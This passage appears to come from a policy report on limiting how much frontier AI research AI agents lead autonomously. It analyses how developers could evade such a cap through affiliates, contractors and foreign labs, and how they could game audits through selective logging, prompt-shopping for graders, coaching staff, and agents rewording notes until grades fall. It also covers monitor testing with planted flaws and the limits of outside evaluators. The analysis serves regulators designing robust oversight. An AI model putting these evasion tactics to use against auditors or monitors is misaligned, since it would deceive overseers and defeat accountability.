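A developer could label every task correctly and still get under the cap by having another organisation do some of the AI-led work. If the cap covers only research the developer performs itself, the firm with 30 AI-led tasks and 70 assisted ones can hand 13 of the AI-led tasks to another company. Its own share falls to 17 / 87, or 19.5%, the same as if it had given those tasks up. But agents still lead the tasks, the results still go into the firm's next model, and the two companies' combined share is still 30 / 100.

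### Five routes out of the count

The firm could set up a small subsidiary. A cap would probably exempt companies below some size, and a new subsidiary with no sales and no large models of its own might qualify.

A developer could pay an independent contractor for a result, such as a data filter that raises a small model's mathematics score by an agreed amount. The contract needn't specify whether people or AI do the work, and a contractor outside the cap has no reason to record how much of it is automated.

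A developer could use a laboratory abroad, where the regulator may have no power to inspect the logs. It could form a joint venture with another developer, so that neither clearly controls the company doing the research. Or it could buy algorithms, datasets or models that someone else's AI agents have already produced, so that it hasn't commissioned the work.

If *A* of a firm's *N* tasks are AI-led and the cap is *k*, the number it has to move is:

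tasks to move = (A − kN) / (1 − k)

Under a 20% cap, a firm with 30 AI-led tasks in a hundred would have to move 13 of them elsewhere (10 / 0.8 = 12.5, rounded up). A firm at 50% would have to move 38, and a firm at 90% would have to move 88, leaving only 12 tasks in the capped company. A regulator would probably notice a frontier developer that did almost no research.

### Counting the whole corporate group

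The obvious way to stop a developer from avoiding the cap through a subsidiary is to count related companies together. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already does this for one purpose. The law, which took effect in January 2026, contains no cap but requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

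The statute's revenue test includes the developer's affiliates. According to the definitions reproduced on the legal website CounselStack, an affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is under its control or shares a controller with it, even through intermediaries. So a rich company can't escape the extra duties by training its frontier model in a new subsidiary with no revenue.

But SB 53 adds up the affiliates' revenue, not their research. A subsidiary that develops training methods and never trains a large model isn't a frontier developer, however much revenue its parent has. A cap that copied these definitions would not count the thirteen tasks. To count them, it would have to add up the group's research as well.

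It may also matter who can update the definitions, because a company could set up a subsidiary much faster than a legislature could respond. According to a California State Assembly analysis, before SB 53 passed, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year but, according to National Law Review, can only recommend changes.

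SB 53 was still California's only binding law on frontier developers in mid-November 2026, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, and a US Justice Department task force is targeting the state's AI laws. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, says that California's choices in implementing the law include which companies to cover, and that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes two bills that legislators introduced on 7 December. AB 1 would rewrite SB 53 and lower its computing threshold to 10^25 operations. SB 27 would limit the proportion of computing power going to AI research, which is different from the share of research done autonomously by AI.

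US export controls offer another way to define a group. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps lists of foreign companies that can't receive certain American goods without a licence. A listed company could get around these restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS issued its "affiliates rule", which extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50%.

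According to Kharon, a company that sells information on sanctions risks, listed companies' stakes are added together, so two listed companies with 25% each are enough to restrict a company. The 50% test is applied separately at each level of ownership. If listed companies own 50% of company C, and C owns 50% of company D, then D is restricted too, although the listed companies' indirect stake in D is only 25%. The rule depends on ownership, not control, and it applies only to companies further down the ownership chain, not to a listed company's parent.

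Each test would catch companies that the other misses:

| Relationship to a capped developer | Control test, as in SB 53 | 50% ownership test, as in the export rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary | Counts | Counts |
| Developer owns 49% and appoints the board | Probably counts | Doesn't count |
| Sister company with the same uncapped parent | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Joint venture that three capped developers own equally | Probably doesn't count | Counts |

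A cap could therefore include any company that meets either test.

The US government suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of trade talks with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, the restrictions generally apply only to the listed companies themselves, though acting as a front for one would probably still be illegal. A government could similarly suspend the part of a research cap that covers affiliates, which would let developers avoid the cap by moving work to them.

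A cap also needs a rule for how much of a joint venture's work each owner should report. Suppose two identical firms, each with 30 AI-led and 70 assisted tasks, both move 13 AI-led tasks into a venture that they own equally. If neither counts the venture, both report 19.5%. If both count all 26 of its tasks, each reports 43 / 113, or 38.1%, because each counts the other firm's work as its own. Dividing the tasks by ownership gives the right answer here, 30 / 100, but a developer that owned a tenth of a venture and used all of its results would report too little.

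Counting the whole group together also creates a new way to game the cap. The firm could buy a research company whose people do 50 assisted tasks a year, which would bring the group to 30 AI-led tasks out of 150, or 20%. The firm could get around the rule even if each company in the group also had to comply separately. If the company it bought did 52 assisted tasks and took over 13 AI-led ones, that company would be at 13 out of 65, or 20%, the original firm at 19.5%, and the whole group at 30 out of 152, or 19.7%. This would be expensive, because the firm would have to pay for over 50% more human research. A rule could make it harder by counting only research that contributes to the developer's own models.

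### Attributing work to whoever commissions or uses it

Group-wide counting doesn't include work done by an independent contractor. A cap could include that work by counting research that a developer pays for as the developer's own. The thirteen tasks would then count toward the firm's total again, regardless of who employed the people supervising the agents.

It is hard to decide what counts as commissioning research. Suppose the firm says it would pay well for a better data filter. Three small companies each have their AI agents build one, and the firm buys the best. The firm has then had its research done without anyone signing a research contract.

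A broader rule would count the work behind anything the developer uses. SB 53 seems to count computing power in a similar way. When a developer modifies an existing model, the total includes the original training run. If one company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another continued training it with 2 × 10^25, the second company's model would total 1.1 × 10^26 and exceed the law's threshold of 10^26, although neither stage would exceed it alone.

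Computing power is easier to trace than research, though. Every developer uses published papers and open-source software, and no one could count all the tasks behind them. Products with many buyers are also hard to account for. Suppose a dataset took 40 AI-led tasks to make and twenty companies buy it. If our firm, already at 17 / 87, had to add all 40 tasks, it would report 57 / 127, or 44.9%. If it added only its one-twentieth share, two tasks, it would report 19 / 89, or 21.3%, and still break the cap. A regulator could exempt products on general sale, but then a contractor could advertise its filter to everyone at a price that only one customer would pay.

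| Who does the thirteen tasks | Count the firm only | Count the group | Also count commissioned work | Count everything the firm uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small subsidiary | 19.5% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Contractor | 19.5% | 19.5% | 30% | 30% |
| Independent foreign laboratory | 19.5% | 19.5% | 30% | 30% |
| Joint venture outside the group | 19.5% | 19.5% | 30% | 30% |
| Seller of a finished product | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 30% |

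The middle three rows of the table are based on the assumption that the firm commissions the work and that the regulator can find out how the suppliers did it. But many suppliers won't know or won't say. Under the affiliates rule, an exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but can't verify how much, must get a licence before going ahead. A cap could likewise treat bought-in research as AI-led unless the supplier could show otherwise. This would give suppliers a reason to keep records, but also a reason to relabel their work. It would also disadvantage small suppliers that use human researchers but document it badly.

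Counting commissioned work seems worthwhile, because contracts and payments leave evidence. Counting everything a developer uses is probably unworkable, except for products that suppliers make to order or sell to only one customer.

### Reaching across borders

A national regulator can count a foreign laboratory's work without having authority over the laboratory. It can hold the domestic developer responsible and treat the work as AI-led if the laboratory refuses to open its records. This works only if the developer has something to lose at home, such as its data centres, staff or customers.

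Another US export rule shows how a law can still apply when an activity moves abroad. The United States had restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to, or for, companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China or certain other countries.

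So the rule depends on who benefits from the computing power, not only on where the chips are. It adds together data centres that operate as a single network, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by spreading the work over several sites. A cap could use similar wording to count research done "to or for" a developer anywhere in the world. But companies respond to such wording. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster was advising operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

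BIS also has leverage that a research regulator would lack, because operators of foreign data centres want American chips. A foreign laboratory that already had chips and a capable model would need nothing from the regulator. The November rule also removed one obstacle to sending a model abroad by formally abolishing an export classification for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). BIS had created the classification in January 2025 and announced four months later that it wouldn't enforce the rule containing it.

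People often object to national limits because they fear foreign competitors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. They would start with domestic rules and move to international ones as early as possible. Their argument assumes that American research slows down. If a developer instead moved the research to a laboratory abroad, foreign companies might have easier access to the results than before. IFP thinks policies should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries, and wants US intelligence agencies to get better at tracking foreign AI development.

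### How firms moved emissions out of California

No developer has had to decide whether to move research to avoid a share cap, but some industrial firms have moved pollution to avoid emissions limits. In 2013 California began limiting greenhouse gas emissions through a cap-and-trade programme. Large plants need allowances for what they emit, and they can buy more at auction or from other firms. No other state had such a comprehensive programme, so a firm with plants in several states could produce less in California and more elsewhere.

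*Real effects of climate policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2022) examined whether firms did this, using the emissions that 2,806 plants owned by 511 listed companies had to report to the federal government from 2010 to 2015. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. For example, if emissions fell by 10% at Californian plants and by 4% at comparable plants elsewhere, the estimated effect of the programme would be a fall of 6 percentage points, because the other 4 would probably have happened anyway.

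The researchers also divided the firms by how hard it was for them to raise money. They used six indicators, including firm size, credit ratings and payments to shareholders, all from years before the programme began. The two groups behaved very differently:

| Change after 2013 | Financially constrained firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from Californian plants, relative to plants elsewhere | Down 33% | No clear change |
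| Emissions from their plants in other states, relative to those of firms with no Californian plants | Up 29% | No clear change |
| Total emissions | Up by as much as 21% | No reduction |

Bartram and colleagues attribute the difference to the firms' access to money. A firm that can borrow cheaply pays for the allowances and keeps running every plant that makes a profit. A financially constrained firm has to choose between profitable projects, so a higher cost in California can change which ones it picks. Constrained firms mostly moved production to plants that did similar work and had spare capacity. One oil company cut emissions at a large Californian refinery by 8% over three years and raised them by more than 10% at some of its biggest refineries in states such as Louisiana and Texas.

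The constrained firms' regulated number fell while their total pollution rose, which looks like the strong form of Goodhart's law. The firms weren't randomly constrained, so some other difference between the groups could partly explain the result, although the researchers controlled for several, including size, profitability and debt.

Under a share cap with no allowances for sale, a rich AI developer would have as much reason to move work as a poor one. California's richer firms could buy allowances, at around $12 a tonne, and keep emitting there, but a rich developer would have no such option.

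Bartram and colleagues also cite Akey and Appel (2021), who found that subsidiaries were more likely to increase toxic emissions when their parent companies had better protection from clean-up costs. The increase came from lower spending on pollution control, not from moving production between plants. This suggests that parent companies should be liable for their subsidiaries' penalties under a cap. Otherwise a developer could put AI-led research in a subsidiary with few assets and let the subsidiary pay the fine or go bankrupt.

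### What would keep AI research in place

The constrained firms already had similar plants with room to produce more, but a developer that wanted to move research abroad might struggle to find enough computing power. Frontier work needs thousands of specialised chips. The largest data centres are also hard to hide because they use a lot of space and electricity.

A developer can transfer work to another company without moving any chips. A subsidiary in another country could rent the developer's existing data centre and run the same agents on it over the internet. On paper, the subsidiary would be doing the research abroad, while the chips, the models and perhaps the supervisors stayed where they were. Scarce computing power therefore makes it much harder to move the work than to change which company officially does it.

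Security is a bigger obstacle if the work goes to an outsider. Agents are most useful for AI research if they run on the developer's best model, which may be unreleased. If the developer sends a contractor a copy of the model's weights, someone could steal them from the contractor. The developer could let the contractor use the model remotely instead, but the contractor would still learn a lot about how the developer trains its models, and might also work for a competitor. Using an affiliate is safer, but a cap that counts research across the whole corporate group would cover affiliates.

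The need for key staff would be less of an obstacle to moving work than one might expect, because the AI-led work a developer would want to move is also the easiest to staff elsewhere. Suppose again that an AI-led task takes an hour of a researcher's time and an assisted task takes eight. Thirteen AI-led tasks would need 13 hours of human work, compared with 104 if people directed them closely.

Some tasks would be much easier to move than others. A contractor could test data filters on small models with little help from the developer, but repairing a large training run overnight requires access to the run and its code. The firm at 30% could probably find thirteen self-contained tasks to send out, but a firm at 90% would have to send out nearly everything.

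### Restricting the research everywhere

An international agreement would make moving abroad less useful, because the same rules would apply there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed proposal for restricting AI research in this way. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

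The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would go much further than a share cap. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22, and require clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, to be in monitored facilities. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, whether people or agents did it. Scher and colleagues consider the research ban necessary because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a given model by a factor of about three each year. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, three years from now 16 chips could do what takes 432 today (16 × 3³), and small unmonitored laboratories would become dangerous.

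To check that nobody was doing banned research, countries would gather intelligence, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. A new method would be evidence that someone had done banned research.

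A regulator could use that last idea to enforce a share cap. If a developer's new model used a training method that was missing from its research records, an auditor could ask where the method came from. If the developer said it had read about the method in a paper or bought it from a supplier, the auditor could check the paper's date or the supplier's contract. This would help uncover outside research even when the regulator had no access to the laboratory that did it.

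Countries outside the agreement would remain a problem. Coalition members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips. Companies in those countries could still rent chips inside the coalition, under monitoring, although Scher and colleagues say the coalition could ban this too. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist and propose building up to it in stages.

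Automated research may also be hard for the plan to detect. The plan would monitor chips for the training of new models but let people go on using existing ones. An agent doing AI research is an existing model in use, so its work could look like ordinary chatbot traffic to a monitor looking for training runs. Scher and colleagues recognise that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Claude already leads a good part of Anthropic's AI research, so that point may be close. The interviews would also become less useful, because fewer people would need to know about each project.

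## What would an auditor have to check, and how could the audit be gamed?

To confirm that AI did 20% of a developer's research autonomously, an auditor would need a complete list of the developer's research, a fair sample from that list, and a reliable rating of how automated each sampled task was. The auditor would also have to check whether the people named on work labeled as AI-assisted directed it. A developer could interfere with each step. No cap of this kind exists, so nobody has audited one, but outside evaluators have started working inside AI companies, and researchers have proposed stricter checks.

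### Choosing which days count

A firm that knows when the auditor will look can schedule fewer AI-led tasks for that period. Suppose the firm with 30 AI-led tasks and 70 assisted ones does 25 tasks a week for four weeks, and the auditor always examines the first week. The firm schedules only 5 AI-led tasks for that week, so it reports 5 / 25, or 20%. Over the other three weeks, agents lead 25 of the 75 tasks, or 33%.

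American air pollution has followed a similar pattern. Under the Clean Air Act, many monitoring stations measured particle pollution only once every six days, on dates the government published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare those days with the days in between, and found that pollution in the monitored areas was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Weekly habits can't explain the gap, because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week equally often. The gap was larger when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the federal standard. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that they helped organise the reductions.

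An effect of 1.6% is small, but a developer could reschedule its agents by changing a setting, which is much easier than persuading thousands of drivers and factories in a city to pollute less. Unlike smoke, though, logs can be kept and examined later. An auditor can pick a week at random after it has ended, when the developer can no longer rearrange the work. The rule would then have to stop developers from deleting or editing their logs before the auditor asks for them.

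### Keeping work off the logged platform

Checking random dates doesn't help if the firm never logs some of the work. If 30 of its 100 tasks are AI-led and it leaves 13 of those unlogged, it reports 17 / 87, or 19.5%, instead of 30%. It would report the same share if it had sent those 13 tasks to a contractor.

Existing logs have gaps that a firm could exploit. Anthropic's monitoring figures cover only one internal platform, and Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI reports monitoring its models across "most" deployment settings. When researchers use AI tools on their own machines, according to Bodkin and colleagues, a company can track this only by getting the researchers' cooperation, monitoring the machines closely, or guessing from the style of the code. Many gaps are unintentional, because staff often adopt a new tool before anyone connects it to the logging system. A capped firm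 could deliberately delay connecting the tools that its most autonomous agents use.

An auditor could compare the logs with the computing power the firm used. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a database accounting for all its computing power, workload by workload. A large unlogged project would leave unexplained chip-hours. Dean and Larsen argue that basic logging isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

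If the same error applied to tasks, the firm could hide 6 AI-led tasks and report 24 / 94, or 25.5%, which is still over the cap. But tasks vary widely in how much computing power they need. Thirteen experiments on small models might together use less than 1% of a frontier developer's chips, so the computing power missing from the report could easily be smaller than the error.

### Choosing who grades the work

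If a developer chooses the AI model that rates autonomy, or writes its instructions, the developer can lower the reported share without altering the records. It might tell the model to assume that a person made the decision whenever the evidence is unclear. This instruction would move most borderline tasks from AL4 to AL3, even though it sounds reasonable.

The firm can lower its reported share without a biased instruction by trying many versions of the rating prompt and using the one that gives the lowest result. Suppose its true share is 23%, and it tries twenty versions that are each right on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the twenty readings will on average be about 3.7 points too low. The firm can therefore expect to find a version that reports about 19.3%, and can truthfully describe that version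 as an unbiased method.

A developer could also game an audit through the way it summarises evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer in a survey of staff about the company's use of its models. METR also criticised the survey's sample size and framing. It agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but not that the report's evidence was enough to establish it. The miscount may well have been an accident, but a developer under a cap would have a reason to correct only the errors that raised its reported share.

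A regulator could choose the rating model and the prompt itself. But a firm with access to the same model could test its records before submitting them, and have an agent reword the project notes until the grades fell. The regulator could keep the prompt secret and change it regularly, though figures from different years might then not be comparable.

Human auditors could regrade a random sample instead, but a small sample would give an imprecise estimate. If they graded 400 tasks and found that 20% were AI-led, the margin of error from sampling alone would be about 4 percentage points either way, so they couldn't tell a firm at 20% from one at 23%. With 15,000 tasks, roughly the number in Anthropic's index, the margin would shrink to about 0.6 points, but no team of people could examine that many carefully. A sensible compromise might be to have a model grade every task and have people measure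 how often it errs and in which direction.

### Testing whether people understand the research

Someone who closely directed a piece of research should be able to explain it. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether they can through comprehension audits, which resemble a doctoral oral exam.

Auditors would first spend about two weeks learning how the developer works. They would then follow its experiments and code changes and choose a "contribution" to examine, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method. Bodkin and colleagues define a contribution by its purpose and effect, so it might include hundreds of code changes. Splitting the work into more tickets therefore wouldn't change what the auditors examine.

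The auditors first read the code, results and decision records without telling the people responsible for the work. They then call those people at short notice to a meeting that might last up to 90 minutes. If the contribution were a filter that removes near-duplicate documents, the auditors might ask why the team chose its cut-off, what the filter deletes by mistake and which results were unexpected. The team may use AI tools to find and display its work but not to produce answers.

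For each important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to answer the auditors' questions, but nobody has to know everything. The auditors expect a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and good familiarity with the results. They don't expect anyone to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because researchers generally don't understand this well.

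| Grade | When auditors give it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Somebody could explain every aspect they examined well enough | None, though auditors may recommend improvements |
| Conditional pass | The gaps are in a less important part, or follow from a colleague's departure | The team must fix them by a deadline |
| Failure | The team doesn't understand something important | The developer pauses releases that depend on the work until the team fixes the problem |

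A research unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything. A team could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal.

The auditors can examine only a small part of the research, so they need to know how many audits are enough. Suppose a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail. A randomly chosen audit then misses the problem with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent audits all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. So:

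chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of contributions would fail, 22 audits give a chance of 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. Bodkin and colleagues calculate the number of audits for several cases:

| Contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

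The failure rate at frontier developers might not be low. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Auditors can't tell from one failure how common failures are. If one of 22 audits fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to more than 20%. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore treat a failure as a reason to look more closely.

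The more serious problem is that *f* is the failure rate only among contributions on the auditors' list, so a developer can lower it by leaving failures off. Suppose a developer has 1,000 contributions, 100 of which would fail, and it keeps 80 of those off the list. The failure rate on the list drops from 10% to 20 / 920, or 2.2%, and 22 audits now have only a 38% chance of finding a failure. If the developer keeps all 100 off the list, the chance is zero, regardless of the number of audits. Random sampling prevents a developer from guessing which listed contributions will be audited, but it doesn't detect contributions missing from the list.

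Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that covert research can escape the audits, but reply that frontier research eventually needs a lot of computing power and that developers already track which projects get it. This is a good answer for secret training runs, but a weaker one for small experiments or research that an affiliate does on its own chips.

A firm could also coach its staff for the audit. An agent could write a study guide for every contribution, and the researchers could read it once they heard about the audit. The team could send its most articulate member, or get answers from an AI during the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues respond that short notice leaves little time to cram, and that auditors can ask unexpected follow-up questions and fail a team they suspect of cheating. The auditors would also look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it, and would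 ask people to say if they had learned something afterwards. A failed audit shouldn't affect anyone's performance review, so that it's easier for people to be honest.

These measures would probably expose a team that knew almost nothing about its project. They would work less well against a firm that had its agents produce convincing decision records during the work. Staff who study what the agents did should pass even if agents led every step, so the audit could disprove a claim of close human direction but not confirm it. The questions about process are the most useful for a share cap, because someone who learned the design from a summary may still be unable to say which alternatives the team rejected and why.

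No developer has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months, using about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of the developer's. That seems like little time for a company with thousands of employees. But the pilot would carry no penalties, so it would show little about how firms would behave if they faced them.

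### Planting errors to see who notices

Seeded-flaw tests examine what reviewers actually do. Someone deliberately inserts errors into the agents' work, for instance a code change with a hidden way of bypassing security, and counts how many get through. Pistillo and colleagues define the miss rate as the share of planted flaws that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers identify:

miss rate = flaws that nobody catches / flaws planted

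Suppose auditors plant 200 flaws. The monitors catch 150 and pass the other 50 to people, who catch 20. The overall miss rate is 30 / 200, or 15%, but the people missed 30 of the 50 flaws that reached them, or 60%. Because a share cap is about human involvement, the auditors would need to report both rates. Otherwise a developer could improve its score by buying better monitors even as its reviewers became less attentive.

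Planting more flaws also gives a more precise estimate of how often reviewers miss them. If reviewers miss 4 out of 20, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 6% and 44%. If they miss 40 out of 200, the range is roughly 15% to 26%.

Other fields already use such tests. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the US Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fictitious weapons into airport screeners' live X-ray feeds to measure how often the screeners spot them. American clinical laboratories must, or face sanctions, analyse samples whose contents are known to the regulator but not to them. In AI, Apollo Research has planted failures in records of real agent activity to test the automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

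Reviewers may behave differently if they suspect that auditors are testing them with planted flaws. A firm could tell its staff which month the auditors are coming, or send any work that looks planted to a few specialists. It could also train a model to recognise planted flaws, which might resemble one another more than real ones do. Pistillo and colleagues concede that such tests plausibly overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work, so it would be safer to treat the result as the best the reviewers can do.

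Auditors could partly solve this problem by planting a few flaws every week instead of running one large test a year. Airport screening uses a similar method. If any bag might contain a fictitious weapon on any day, screeners have a reason to stay alert all the time. But unlike a fake weapon in an X-ray image, a planted flaw in training code could damage a real model if nobody removed it. Somebody at the developer would therefore probably have to know where the flaws are, and that person could warn the reviewers.

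Auditors could also look back at real defects. Chan and colleagues propose *oversight effectiveness retrospectives*, in which a developer examines the errors it has discovered and how much review each had received. If reviewers caught 90% of the planted flaws, but most of the serious real ones came from work they had approved, the test was probably too easy or the reviewers knew about it. This method works only after the errors have caused trouble.

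If people miss a large share of the mistakes in work that a firm calls assisted, that would cast doubt on the label. But people also overlook mistakes in work they directed themselves, so the auditors would need a comparison, such as the miss rate on projects where everyone agrees that people were in charge.

### What METR was able to see at Anthropic

Many of these checks would be easier for an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic said it planned to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor figures such as its index of research automation. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive this kind of access.

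METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the fullest trial of outside access so far. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research rather than how much of the research AI leads, but an auditor of a share cap would face many of the same difficulties.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes training metrics and forecasts for a future model. But Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased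 models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. The evaluators therefore relied largely on records Anthropic had produced.

METR's central estimate was that the pace of improvement had doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The public part of the argument uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR put the speed-up on that index at 1.9 times, but other ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

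That range matters for a share cap because reasonable choices of method changed the answer by a factor of more than two, even though capable outsiders had spent eleven weeks inside the company with unusually good access. An autonomous share may be easier to measure than an acceleration, since an auditor can look at individual tasks. But a firm that reported 19% could probably use an equally reasonable method to defend almost any figure the auditor disputed.

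Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of the bottlenecks in its research.

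Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a competitor could learn a lot from the redacted details. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. But a firm hiding a breach of the cap could give the same reason. A complete list of research tasks, with the people and agents that worked on each, would be among the most commercially sensitive documents a developer has.

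METR's terms let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table describing the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Its terms had been weaker in an earlier, lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed that review altogether, though it made no redactions.

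The assessment also gives an example of careful wording near a threshold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with the estimate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A developer with a best estimate of 19.7% for its autonomous share could give the public a similarly accurate but uninformative assurance.

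Pistillo and colleagues report that the planned check of computing power for safety ended midway. Bot Mutiny confirms this and adds that Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusion. Neither account gives a reason, and the change doesn't show that the figures were wrong. But a developer that can remove a question during an audit can wait to see what the auditor is likely to conclude before deciding whether to remove it. A mandatory audit would have to fix its scope in advance.

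Evaluators can also become too dependent on the company they examine. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies. However, METR accepts free use of their models. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

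Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. This addresses financial conflicts of interest better than it addresses access. Bodkin and colleagues would go further by making audits mandatory and not letting developers choose their auditors. Pistillo and colleagues would have developers report confidentially to the government, with independent or government assessors checking the reports. A regulator could then see evidence that the public can't, so developers could no longer cite commercial secrecy as a reason to withhold it from everyone.

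Even full access might not be enough to audit a firm determined to game the process. METR's evaluators warned after completing their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that their practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". They have much better access now, but Anthropic invited them, and no legal limit depended on their findings.

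### Whether employees would speak up

Employees could tell an auditor about things that no log contains, such as an unlisted project or a manager's instruction to stage human decisions. As a rough estimate, if 50 people know about a scheme and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If only 10 people know, it falls to 18%. A firm could therefore reduce the risk of a report by telling as few people as possible, and automation would make this easier because AI-led work needs fewer staff.

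The chance of a report also depends heavily on how safe people feel. If fear of dismissal cut each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one report from a group of 50 would fall from 64% to 22%. People don't actually decide independently, since colleagues talk to one another, and one visible dismissal could discourage all of them at once.

A firm could also control interviews by choosing whom the evaluators meet, having a manager or lawyer sit in, or requiring staff to send all answers through one office. Some control over sensitive information is legitimate, so an outsider would find it hard to tell ordinary confidentiality from obstruction.

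Suppose a developer dismissed a researcher for giving an evaluator confidential information. The developer could say that the researcher broke a reasonable security rule, and the researcher could say that the evaluator needed the information for the audit.

Outsiders might never learn who was right, but the effect on other employees may matter more to an auditor. Anyone who later noticed a mislabelled project would have to consider whether telling an evaluator about it could also get them dismissed, and might say nothing even if the developer would never have objected.

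Scher and colleagues rely on protected whistleblowers in their proposed international agreement, and Bodkin and colleagues want protection against retaliation for anyone taking part in a comprehension audit. For a share cap, this protection would have to cover ordinary conversations with evaluators as well as formal complaints, because an employee may know only that one project looks odd, and the auditor may be the only person who can check that project against the figure the developer reported.

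## Could the rule be written so that gaming pays less?

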